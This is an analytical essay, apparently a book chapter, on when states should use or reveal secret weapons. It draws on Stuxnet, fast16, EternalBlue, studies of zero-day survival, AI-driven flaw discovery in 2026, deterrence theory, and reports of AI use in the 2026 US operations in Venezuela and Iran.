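By late September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) attributes its spread beyond Natanz to a programming error. Langner thinks this is impossible, because an infected controller held no component that could spread the worm back to an engineer's laptop. He thinks contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients, whose contractors carried it further. Symantec's analysts traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, which fits his account.

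The worm did no deliberate damage to machines that lacked the right equipment, but each copy gave somebody another chance to find it. After VirusBlokAda found it, its secrets became public within weeks. Microsoft issued a general warning on 16 July 2010 and repaired the first of the four flaws on 2 August. Four days later Symantec reported that the worm could hide its own instructions inside industrial controllers. By 22 August the infected computers in Iran had stopped contacting the attackers' servers, probably because Iran had blocked the connection.

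Iran, the intended victim, did little of the work of analyzing Stuxnet. A member of its computer emergency team told Langner that the team ran no tests of its own in 2010 and followed the foreign researchers' findings. In the Second World War, a captured device helped only the side that captured it, unless that side chose to share. Stuxnet, however, reached commercial analysts in several countries, who had customers to protect and published what they found. They included analysts at an American company, although Stuxnet was an American weapon.

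Microsoft's repairs did not remove the weaknesses in the industrial controllers. Langner points out that Stuxnet used the controllers' ordinary features, which their makers cannot fix overnight like a bug. He expected other attackers to study its methods and apply them to power stations and chemical plants, whose standard equipment makes them easier to plan an attack on than a secret enrichment plant. Axelrod and Iliev count the alarm Stuxnet caused as a benefit too, since owners of such plants in the United States could no longer treat the danger as hypothetical.

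Iran was also learning how to attack. In August 2012 a data-wiping program spread to 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It did not reach the separate networks that controlled oil production, and mistakes in the code suggest that its makers rushed. An American intelligence document from 2013, which The Intercept published in 2015, noted that a similar attack had hit Iran's own oil industry in April 2012 and that Iran had shown it could learn from what others did. Iran had copied the idea of wiping computers, which is far simpler than anything in Stuxnet.

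### Whether the attackers had to hurry

Axelrod and Iliev use their model to explain the timing of Stuxnet. They assume that the worm's persistence was low, because it relied on four zero-days that others might find, and that it had a fairly good chance of surviving use, because its makers had hidden it well. Both conditions favour early use. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's nuclear programme would be worth much less once Iran had the means to make a bomb. The makers did use Stuxnet early, so the model seems to fit.

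Part of this explanation doesn't fit the first version. According to McDonald and colleagues, that version exploited no Microsoft flaws, so the four zero-days can't explain why the attackers released it in 2007. It did exploit a flaw in Siemens engineering software, but the public catalogue of software flaws lists that one under 2012, two years after the worm's discovery, so the flaw outlasted the operation that depended on it.

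Relying on four zero-days does not necessarily give a weapon low persistence either. Axelrod and Iliev themselves cite a study in which independent researchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws in two web browsers over three years. If each of the four Windows flaws had independently faced the same risk of rediscovery, and the weapon had needed all four, it would still have had a 93 to 96 per cent chance of lasting a year.

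A flaw remained useful to Stuxnet's makers until somebody repaired it, no matter how many other people had found it. A criminal program was using one of the flaws Stuxnet exploited by November 2008, and a security magazine described another in April 2009, but Microsoft did not repair them until August and September 2010. Stuxnet's makers added the first of these flaws to the worm in March 2010, more than fifteen months after criminals had begun using it.

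Two other parts of the weapon were likely to stop working sooner. The first version needed a person to bring it to the right computer. Langner infers that the attackers had lost this access, because the later version could spread by itself. The valve attack also depended on the exact arrangement of the centrifuges. Iran later changed the number of machines in each group, which would have made that attack useless. The attackers had good reason to expect low persistence, though not the reason Axelrod and Iliev give.

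The early use of Stuxnet is a weak test of the model. Under the threshold rule, a holder facing very high stakes should use a secret at almost any level of persistence, so the 2007 decision would fit the rule whatever the true numbers were. A case with moderate stakes would be a better test.

President Barack Obama's decision in 2010 comes closer. The New York Times reports that he accelerated the attacks even after part of the operation had become public. Once outsiders were examining the worm, its persistence was close to zero, so there was little reason to save it for later. But his advisers also told him that the worm was still causing trouble at Natanz and that it was unclear how much the Iranians understood, which would have been reason enough to continue even if he had never considered that the worm might expire.

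Langner offers a rival explanation for the later attacks. The new version was simpler and much easier to detect than the old one, and he suspects that its makers had come to see Natanz as a trial of a new kind of weapon. Discovery would then have done them less harm, because it would show other governments what the United States could do. He has no direct evidence of their motives. A team that had lost its original access to the plant and was improvising another way in might have produced the same clumsy code.

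### Sabotage hidden for twenty years

In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described an older sabotage program called fast16. Its makers had compiled it on 30 August 2005. It stayed out of public view for more than twenty years, compared with less than three for Stuxnet.

Fast16 altered the results of computer simulations. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms that it targeted two commercial programs that engineers use to model crashes and explosions, and that it acted only when the simulated material reached a density that uranium can reach only inside an exploding nuclear device. It then falsified the calculated pressure, so an engineer would probably have concluded that the design was failing. The physicist David Albright is confident that the target was Iran's nuclear weapons programme, though he cannot exclude North Korea or Syria.

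The program's effect appeared to users as disappointing numbers on a screen. It copied itself to other computers on the same network, so repeating the calculation on another machine gave the same wrong answer. Its makers designed it not to leave that network, and it would not install itself if it detected any of 18 security products. These precautions kept it away from the outsiders who discovered Stuxnet.

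The makers also had to keep up with their target. Fast16 contained separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software. Symantec found signs that the makers had added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because puzzled engineers had gone back to software they trusted. Each change of version could have disabled the weapon, and its makers could have responded only if they had a steady supply of intelligence about the target. Ordinary Windows upgrades would eventually have made the weapon unusable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that its central component cannot run on Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009, or on anything later.

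The same article repeats SentinelOne's claim that fast16 is at least five years older than Stuxnet, which is true only if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery. Zero Day calls the two contemporaries because preparations for Stuxnet were under way by late 2005.

A leak led to the discovery of fast16. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), one of which mentioned fast16 by name. Somebody submitted a copy of fast16 to a virus-scanning service that October. A researcher noticed it in 2019 but deciphered it only years later, when he and a colleague used AI. Nobody has established whether the victims ever found it, so we know only that the public was unaware of it for twenty years. Outsiders cannot count the programs that are still hidden, so the known cases probably understate how long a careful attack can last.

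### EternalBlue

The Shadow Brokers did more harm with EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in their file sharing. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. The tool had evidently stayed secret despite heavy use, and some officials had worried about what would happen if it got out. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

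On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It locked their files and demanded payment, and in England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited had been available for two months, but many owners had not installed it.

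NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began with an infected update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. American officials blamed the Russian military and estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya spread using EternalBlue, but it also stole passwords, which let it enter computers whose owners had installed the patch. Nobody can say how much of the damage came from the American tool.

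North Korean and Russian attackers were using EternalBlue within weeks of the leak. Someone who obtains working code has no parts to make, unlike the German engineers who spent more than two years copying the captured magnetron radar. But the code still has to suit the new user's purpose. A general tool for entering Windows computers, such as EternalBlue, suits almost any attacker, while Stuxnet's instructions for one arrangement of Iranian centrifuges were far less useful to anyone else.

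Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) reported that a Chinese espionage group had been using a version of an NSA tool since March 2016, thirteen months before the Shadow Brokers published it. The Chinese version differed from the leaked one. Symantec's analysts thought the group had most likely built it from traces of an American attack that it had observed on a network. Other possibilities they mentioned included theft from a poorly guarded server and help from an insider. If the group did work from traces, then using the tool in an ordinary operation exposed enough for a rival to copy it, without any captured file or published code. The NSA may have gone on using the tool without knowing that a rival had it.

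### How long unknown flaws lasted

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how long zero-days survive. People did nearly all the searching for these flaws then, so the figures are now out of date.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of undisclosed flaws in software. The exploits came from a private group that had developed them between 2002 and 2016, which gave the researchers a rare look at secrets that their holders had kept. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stock.

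*Taking Stock* (2017), a Harvard study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, found much more rediscovery. It examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws were discovered independently at least twice within a year.

The difference matters most for a weapon that needs several flaws at once. If it needs four and the risks are independent, it has a 79 per cent chance of lasting a year at RAND's rate and a 41 to 52 per cent chance at the Harvard rates.

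Both samples probably mislead somewhat. The Harvard team counted flaws that people had reported to software makers, often for a reward. Reward hunters tend to search the same popular programs at the same time, so they often find the same flaws. RAND's exploits came from a single skilled group that may have looked where few others did. RAND also counted only public rediscoveries, and a rival intelligence service that finds a flaw has no reason to announce it. RAND's figure is probably the better guide to when a flaw will stop working, but it probably understates the chance that an enemy has already found the same flaw.

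### The search speeds up

By the middle of November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. According to the news site Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, about the same share as before. If that share is right, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled along with the total. AI systems were also finding weaknesses in cryptography, some of which Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

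As Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014, when they considered the growing market for zero-days, faster searching should lower the threshold for use. Their model gives a rough idea of how much. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a persistence of about 0.87 a year. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for a zero-day attack, which by the same calculation gives a survival after use of about 0.31. The table starts from these two probabilities, with a discount factor of 0.9, and shows the effect of faster discovery by outsiders, which lowers both in proportion. It uses the same ordinary and doubling dice as before.

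| Speed of discovery by outsiders | Persistence | Threshold when faces pay 1 to 6 | Value of the secret | Threshold when faces pay 1 to 32 | Value of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the older studies | 0.87 | 3 | 5.4 | 16 | 20.6 |
| Twice as fast | 0.75 | 3 | 4.9 | 8 | 17.2 |
| Four times as fast | 0.56 | 2 | 4.4 | 8 | 14.2 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.23 | 1 | 3.8 | 2 | 11.5 |

With ordinary stakes, doubling the rate of discovery does not change the best policy but reduces the secret's value to its holder by about a tenth. The effect is stronger when each level of stakes is twice the one before, which is closer to the pattern in international politics. A holder who would have saved a flaw for stakes of 16 should use it at 8 if discovery becomes twice as fast, and at 2 if it becomes ten times as fast.

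The number of recorded flaws is only a rough guide to which row applies. Many of the new discoveries are in obscure programs that no intelligence service would bother to attack, so the risk to a secret stock may have grown more slowly than the total. Or it may have grown faster, because people who use similar AI systems on the same software are likely to find the same flaws. Nobody has published a study like RAND's for 2026.

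### Slow repairs and new flaws

An attacker can still use a flaw that a defender has found until somebody repairs it, and in 2026 repairs lagged far behind discovery. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In November VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. By that count about 4 per cent had a repair, though the share should rise because some of the others were reported recently. Repairs were often slow before AI as well. In an older study that Axelrod and Iliev cite, about 30 per cent of published flaws still had no repair after a month. WannaCry showed that owners can also take a long time to install an available repair.

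Slow repair therefore keeps persistence higher than the discovery figures alone would imply, but it gives the holder little reason to wait. Once a flaw has been reported, more people know of it and its remaining life is probably short, so a holder who learns of the report should use the flaw soon or give it up.

The supply of flaws is also renewable. Axelrod and Iliev mention more than 400 serious flaws found in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012, and each new version of a program can introduce more. The RAND researchers found that the group they studied typically took about three weeks to turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit. AI should make exploits even easier to replace, at least until defenders have searched the important programs so thoroughly that few flaws remain.

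If replacing a lost secret costs less than the secret is worth, the holder risks only the replacement cost. In Axelrod and Iliev's original example, the expected loss from exposure was about 2.08, so the holder did better to wait for a roll of at least 3. If a replacement costs 1 on the same scale, the expected loss falls to 0.36, and the holder should use the secret on any roll. A low replacement cost protects an attacker from running out of weapons, but it further lowers the threshold for use.

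A complete cyberweapon is harder to replace than a software flaw. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten main developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner thinks the attackers must also have built working centrifuges and run them with real uranium gas, because empty machines would have behaved differently. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to get the program inside, and a new Windows flaw could not have replaced any of this.

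*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions earlier work in which estimates of what an attack costs differed by a factor of a million. A criminal for whom any badly maintained computer will do can replace a lost flaw within days and has little reason to save one. An intelligence service that has spent years getting into a single guarded plant has much more to lose, but faster discovery of flaws threatens only part of that work. New equipment, a change of layout or the departure of one well-placed contractor can also end the operation before the weapon's first use.

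## Showing a weapon to deter instead of using it

If a weapon may become ineffective before anyone needs it, its holder has a reason to benefit from it early. The holder can do this without attacking, because a rival that believes the weapon exists and works may decide not to start a war, or may give way in a dispute.

Secret capabilities are badly suited to deterrence. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, told an interviewer that "there's no deterrence in a black [secret] program" (quoted in Mahnken). The Soviet Union built Perimetr to launch its nuclear missiles even after an attack had killed its leaders, but for some time it kept the system secret, so Perimetr could not deter such an attack. If a state merely announces that it can switch off a rival's missiles or find its submarines, Green and Long expect the rival to dismiss the claim. Proof is more convincing, but it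 may show the rival what to fix.

### Why states do not simply tell each other their strength

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, since war destroys lives and wealth and both sides would usually do better to agree to roughly the same settlement without fighting. Part of his answer was that each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them.

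Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and a war would cost each of them 0.05. If their chances of winning are equal, each would get 0.45 on average from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each at least that much. Now suppose one state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.7. It should refuse any share below 0.65. Its rival still thinks the chances are equal and will concede at most 0.55, so they fight. If the rival knew about the weapon, it would concede up to 0.75.

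A state with a secret weapon can't deter a rival just by describing it, because a state without one would gain from making the same claim. The holder could prove its claim, but if the proof lets the rival counter the weapon before fighting starts, the two sides' chances of winning are equal again and the holder has lost its secret for nothing.

Later work building on Fearon's added a reason for strong states to look weak. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* models a crisis in which a strong state wants to seem strong to get a better deal, but would rather seem weak if war breaks out, because it could then surprise its enemy, so it sometimes does best by pretending to be weak. Lindsey (2018), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that a misinformed enemy may also choose the wrong strategy, and that this military gain can exceed anything the state would win in negotiations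 by telling the truth. A rival therefore learns little when a state says nothing about its weapons.

### When a long rivalry favours showing

Most earlier writers concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, think this is too strong for long peacetime rivalries. According to Holmes's summary of their argument, earlier research focused on crises and wars, when a leak could lose a state a battle within days. In peacetime a state is also trying to impress allies, undecided governments and its own voters, and the political gain may be worth some military loss.

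A state is more likely to signal a capability when it has or could build another that does the same job, and when its rival will be slow to respond. It should conceal a capability that is unique and easy to counter.

Axelrod's threshold rule gives a similar answer if showing a secret counts as using it. Let d be the political gain from showing it, and let S now be the chance that the secret still works in the period after the display. Showing it is worthwhile if d ≥ w(P − S)V. The table gives the right-hand side, the expected loss, for the die game with faces worth 1 to 6, w = 0.9 and P = 0.8. I assume that S is 0.4 against a quick rival and 0.7 against a slow one, and that a holder with a substitute loses only the cost of the substitute.

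| | Quick rival | Slow rival |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 2.08 | 0.85 |
| Substitute costs 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Either condition alone cuts the loss by more than half, so a holder with a cheap substitute might reasonably show its secret even to a quick rival. The numbers are only illustrative.

Green and Long give an example near each end of the scale. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington gave no hint of it because the Americans had nothing like it in reserve and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. The programme is still only alleged, but if the account is true, the secret reached the other side anyway, and the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their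 nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

The Reagan administration risked relatively little intelligence by publishing radio intercepts after the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007. The Americans had other ways of listening to Soviet air defences. To block the interception, the Soviets would have needed to change their procedures and encryption at great expense, and their air defence force was a powerful bureaucracy that was likely to resist. The administration wanted to embarrass Moscow, not deter it, but a government that reveals a weapon as a deterrent must also consider how easily its enemy could adapt and what other capabilities it would still have.

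### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long's main case is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed and followed them with quieter submarines of its own. In 1969 the American submarine *Lapon* trailed a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic for 47 days. The Navy had no comparable way of finding these submarines and feared that the Soviets would build quieter ones if they learned of the tracking, so both conditions favoured secrecy.

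When the Walker spy ring gave the secret away, the United States got none of the political benefit that revealing it deliberately might have brought. The Soviets built quieter submarines and kept their missile submarines in "bastions", areas near home that ships and aircraft could protect.

By the 1980s the Americans were openly threatening the same submarines. Ford and Rosenberg's *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* describes a plan that explicitly targeted them to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a world war. The Navy held aggressive exercises in seas near the Soviet Union, and in January 1986 its chief, Admiral James Watkins, published a version of the strategy in a magazine. Soviet readers learned that the Navy meant to hunt their missile submarines, but not how it would find them.

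The change partly fits the theory. The Soviets had already pulled back to the bastions and started building quieter boats, so an open threat gave them fewer new ideas than it would have in 1965. But American officials can't have reasoned that the spies had already given everything away, because the exercises began in 1981 and the FBI didn't arrest Walker until 1985.

The threat's effect is also hard to judge. The Soviets kept much of their fleet at home to guard the bastions, which suited the Americans, but American intelligence had concluded before the Navy adopted the strategy that the Soviets already planned to do this. The threat was risky too, because a government that fears losing its nuclear forces early in a war has a reason to launch them sooner.

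### Who else is watching

Allison, Herzog and colleagues responded to the theory in *Correspondence* (2020) by raising the risk that the technology will spread. Green and Long's two conditions concern the loss of a capability to countermeasures, but a display may also encourage imitation by the rival or by a third country that was not its intended audience. The rule for Window accounted for this with the term c, the harm that others do with the same device because the holder went first. Adding c here gives d ≥ w(P − S)V + c.

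How much this matters depends on the technology. A country that learned in 1970 that submarines could be tracked across an ocean still needed seabed microphones, very quiet submarines and years of practice interpreting the sounds. So c was probably small for submarine tracking, and Green and Long's conditions cover most of the cost. The value of c would be much larger for a technique that a competent team could reproduce once it knew someone else had succeeded.

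Holmes objects that a state can often reveal an ability while concealing the hardware behind it. Green and Long had recommended something similar in 2017. Holmes also complicates the point by citing the strategist Edward Luttwak, who compared American and Soviet warships in the 1970s. The Soviets crowded their decks with missiles, guns and aerials. American ships carried better missiles out of sight in their hulls, and looked feeble by comparison. Most onlookers can't judge what is inside a modern weapon, so they judge what they can see. A state may therefore get more political benefit from equipment that looks impressive than from equipment that would win the battle.

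### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

The alleged American deception about stealth aircraft is the best-known attempt to get both deterrence and secrecy. In the early 1980s, French intelligence obtained the "Farewell Dossier", documents on the KGB's efforts to acquire Western technology. Once the Americans knew what the Soviets were looking for, they could prepare false information. One of the campaign's main architects at the CIA later wrote, citing public sources, that the Pentagon had planted misleading information about stealth and other subjects. In 1986, a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking stealth secrets.

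Green and Long suggest that the planted information included enough truth to make stealth credible. In its 1988 assessment, the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system to defeat stealth, but said that what the Soviets had learned had helped them anticipate future threats and had possibly helped them focus their research. So even this partial exposure seems to have helped the Soviets.

The lack of a Soviet system is weak evidence that the deception worked. The 1985 American intelligence estimate had already predicted a long delay for other reasons, so the CIA could have expected to find no system in 1988 even without the deception. There is also no good evidence that Soviet beliefs about stealth led to more caution.

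### Disclosure to make a rival spend

Mahnken considers a different use of disclosure, provoking a rival into spending money badly. The Soviet Union spent about 15 per cent of its military budget on air defence, roughly as much as on its navy. Pentagon planners expected new bombers to make it spend more. After the United States deployed the F-117, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year. Spending on radars and interceptors left less money for weapons that could attack the West.

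A state can also try to deter an enemy with technology that doesn't work. Between February 1983 and June 1984 the US Army tested an interceptor meant to destroy a missile warhead by colliding with it. The test directors secretly planned to blow up the target if the interceptor passed close by, so that the Soviets would think it had hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to look like a hit. For the fourth test the directors removed the explosive but made the target easier for the interceptor's heat sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it.

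The deception was originally meant to keep the Soviets from learning how far American missile defence had got, and later also to make them spend on defences and countermeasures. The Pentagon gave it up, partly because a failed bluff would have damaged the general belief in American technology that made bluffing possible. Soviet leaders did take American missile defence seriously, and Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin to this effect. But Dobrynin was talking about Reagan's announcement of the programme in March 1983, more than a year before the successful test, so the test may have prolonged the alarm but can't have caused it.

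Provoking a rival can easily backfire. At a 1955 air show, the Soviets flew their few M-4 bombers past in a way that made the fleet look much larger. Americans then feared a "bomber gap," and Congress voted more money for the B-52. Mahnken also warns against repeating Cold War methods on China, which has a far stronger economy than the Soviet Union had. Making China spend a billion dollars is a poor bargain if it costs the United States nearly as much.

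He proposes five questions for a government that is considering disclosure:

- How much does the rival think the capability matters?
- How will its bureaucracy react?
- How fast can it respond?
- How much effort will the response take?
- How soon can the holder produce something new?

Domestic politics has often influenced when governments reveal secret weapons. In August 1980, Harold Brown confirmed the existence of stealth technology, partly because the Carter administration was facing an election and wanted to answer criticism for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The announcement shocked the programme's managers. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of revealing the secret for political gain, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. A rival who treats every disclosure as a carefully timed signal will therefore sometimes misread a decision made for electoral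 reasons.

### Revealing a secret during a crisis

Jensen and his co-authors at the Center for Strategic and International Studies built a formal model of a crisis to work out when a state should reveal a secret weapon. In the model, an aggressor and a defender are long-standing rivals, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Each is unsure of the other's strength and resolve, and updates its estimate as it learns more. Both would rather get what they want without war. Revealing the weapon is rational in three situations.

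If a state is much stronger than its rival realises, it can reveal a weapon instead of applying military pressure, for example by sending an aircraft carrier. The rival then corrects its estimate and backs down. This works only if the rival's estimate was far too low and its intelligence services notice the display and interpret it correctly.

When the two sides are about equal, a defender can reveal a weapon to reduce the risk from a reckless opponent. In one hypothetical case, a Chinese leadership blockades Taiwan because it fears decline at home. Seeing an unexpected American weapon might persuade it to reconsider and negotiate. To choose the right display, the United States would need to know a good deal about the Chinese leaders and their relations with the army.

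A state whose reputation has suffered in another war can reveal a weapon to compensate. A December 2024 paper predicted that Russia, after its army's poor showing in Ukraine, would display more new weapons than the United States in the following years. In October 2025, President Putin announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo within a few days of each other. These announcements only mildly support the prediction, because he had first presented both weapons in March 2018, when Russia had no such damage to its reputation to repair.

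Compensation creates a problem for the other two strategies, because if weak states may reveal weapons to hide their weakness, a rival who sees a new weapon can't tell whether its owner is stronger than expected or merely worried. The display then changes the rival's estimate less than the owner hopes. Much also depends on officials interpreting the display calmly while they are frightened and short of time. For this reason, Mahnken thinks disclosure works better in peacetime, and he doubts that a new weapon would override the political motives behind a crisis. The paper presenting the model acknowledges that a badly handled display could cause escalation or just give the enemy time to prepare a countermeasure. It illustrates the three situations mostly with imaginary crises, so the model is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

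### American weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, told a conference near Washington that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend its forces. No American official had said this publicly before. When asked for details, Meink only repeated that the wording had been very well thought out. According to ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026), it is unclear what the weapons are or how long they have been in orbit.

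The disclosure was deliberate and, according to *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (Albon, 2026), part of a wider effort by American officials to speak more openly about fighting in space. A month earlier, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, had said that the United States needed "credible, acknowledged" weapons to restore deterrence (Breaking Defense, 2026). A Space Force spokesperson told ABC News that openness strengthens deterrence and prevents an adversary from miscalculating.

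Meink revealed that the weapons exist and, very roughly, what they are for, but kept secret how they work and how many there are. In *Meink*, Smith (2026) quotes Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security. Samson guesses that the weapons are jammers, which can interfere with a satellite without breaking it into debris. China and Russia can't choose a specific countermeasure based on a guess, because protecting a satellite against jamming is quite different from protecting it against a collision. But they can re-examine years of tracking data for American satellites that have behaved oddly.

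A claim without proof was easier to believe here than in most cases, because people had long assumed that such weapons existed, and Samson says that China and Russia also have space-based jammers. For the same reason, the claim may have done little to change anyone's estimate of American strength. People may have learned more from it about American willingness to fight in space.

In response, China publicly objected to turning space into a battlefield, and Russia said space should be free of all weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *China warns against space 'battlefield' after US says weapons deployed* (2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026) reports that China urged the United States to stop its military build-up in space. Both governments would probably have said much the same whether or not they were deterred. Samson fears that they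 will use the announcement to justify their own weapons, and that the United States, which depends most on satellites, has the most to lose from a conflict in orbit.

If China or Russia doubts that the weapons work, the United States will have trouble proving that they do. It has pledged not to carry out anti-satellite tests that create debris, which rules out the most convincing demonstration. It could jam one of its own satellites while others watched, but they could then record the signal and start designing a defence.

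## Whether military use of an AI lead would reveal it at once

The United States chose its own words when it revealed its weapons in orbit. A state that fought with a covert AI lead would have less control over what it revealed, because the enemy could study what had happened to it. Even if the enemy had never spied on the AI project, it might seem that it would learn of the lead on the first day of fighting. That conclusion depends on four premises:

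1. Military use has effects that the rival observes.
2. The rival traces those effects to AI, rather than to skill, luck, spies or an ordinary weapon.
3. It can infer from them how large the lead is.
4. All of this happens soon enough to matter.

The conclusion depends on all four claims being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have only a 41 per cent chance (0.8 to the fourth power). The real chances are very different for a swarm of drones than for advice to a general.

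### Noticing an effect and blaming AI

Unlike a bombing campaign, a computer intrusion often goes unnoticed by its victim. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when the Americans discovered it in 2023. Lohn points out that attack code does not show up in satellite photographs. He can't say whether better AI will mainly help defenders find intruders or help intruders behave like ordinary users. An AI system that reads intercepted messages has no effect on the enemy until somebody acts on what it finds.

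A rival that notices something unusual still has to explain it. Allied officers blamed submarines for Long Lance torpedo hits for more than a year, partly because they thought such a torpedo impossible. Disbelief would not hide the use of AI in this way, since every general staff knows that AI exists and will think of it early. But suspecting AI is only a small step towards discovering a lead, because the enemy may have used a system that anybody can buy. The rival must also conclude that the enemy's AI was better than its own.

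One successful operation will rarely justify the conclusion that an enemy has a covert AI lead. Suppose a rival puts the chance of such a lead at 5 per cent, and that hackers break into a well-guarded network in 20 per cent of attempts without a lead and 80 per cent with one. By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds of a lead by four and each failure divides them by four. One success raises the rival's estimate to 17 per cent, so skill or luck is still the more likely explanation. Four successes in a row raise it to 93 per cent.

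How many operations it takes depends on how much the lead helps. Let r be the success rate without a lead and p the rate with one. If the lead is real, each operation adds on average

D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)]

to the natural logarithm of the odds. Going from 5 to 90 per cent means multiplying the odds by 171. The logarithm of 171 is 5.14, so the rival needs to see roughly 5.14/D operations.

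| Success rate without a lead | Success rate with a lead | Operations before the rival is 90 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | about 6 |
| 50% | 80% | about 27 |
| 50% | 60% | about 255 |

An AI lead would soon be obvious if it let a military succeed at something it had been failing to do. If it only slightly improved the odds in evenly matched contests, a whole war could pass without anyone being sure the lead existed.

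The calculation overstates what the rival can infer, because it assumes that the rival sees every attempt. In practice, a defender sees only the intrusions it discovers and doesn't know how many other attempts failed. Four break-ins in four attempts would be remarkable, but a team without any lead would have a 59 per cent chance of at least four successes in 20 attempts. Lohn expects AI to let attackers try far more often, so a run of successes may only mean that the enemy is making more attempts. The holder can also pass up opportunities or invent cover stories, as the British did to protect Ultra. A holder collecting intelligence can do this for years, but one trying to win a war mostly can't, and a long run of improbable successes will eventually reveal its lead.

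### How AI's part in the operations of 2026 became public

The fighting of 2026 partly tests this reasoning. In January, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the forces had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through software from the American company Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the news site Axios reported that Anthropic had contacted Palantir to raise concerns about the use of Claude in the raid.

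Anthropic and the Pentagon were already quarrelling over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the quarrel revealed more about how the military was using Claude. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive on 26 February, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the day after that the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

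In that war, American officers chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and command. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Iran could observe the strikes, but the AI's role in them became public by other means. According to another Wall Street Journal report, cited by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, had used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) attributes a more general account of the military's use of AI to Central Command itself.

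Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, then said so on video. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* dates his briefing to 11 March. American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, according to DefenseScoop. Cooper said that advanced AI tools were cutting work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans always made the final decision to shoot. In the passages these outlets quote, he did not name the tools.

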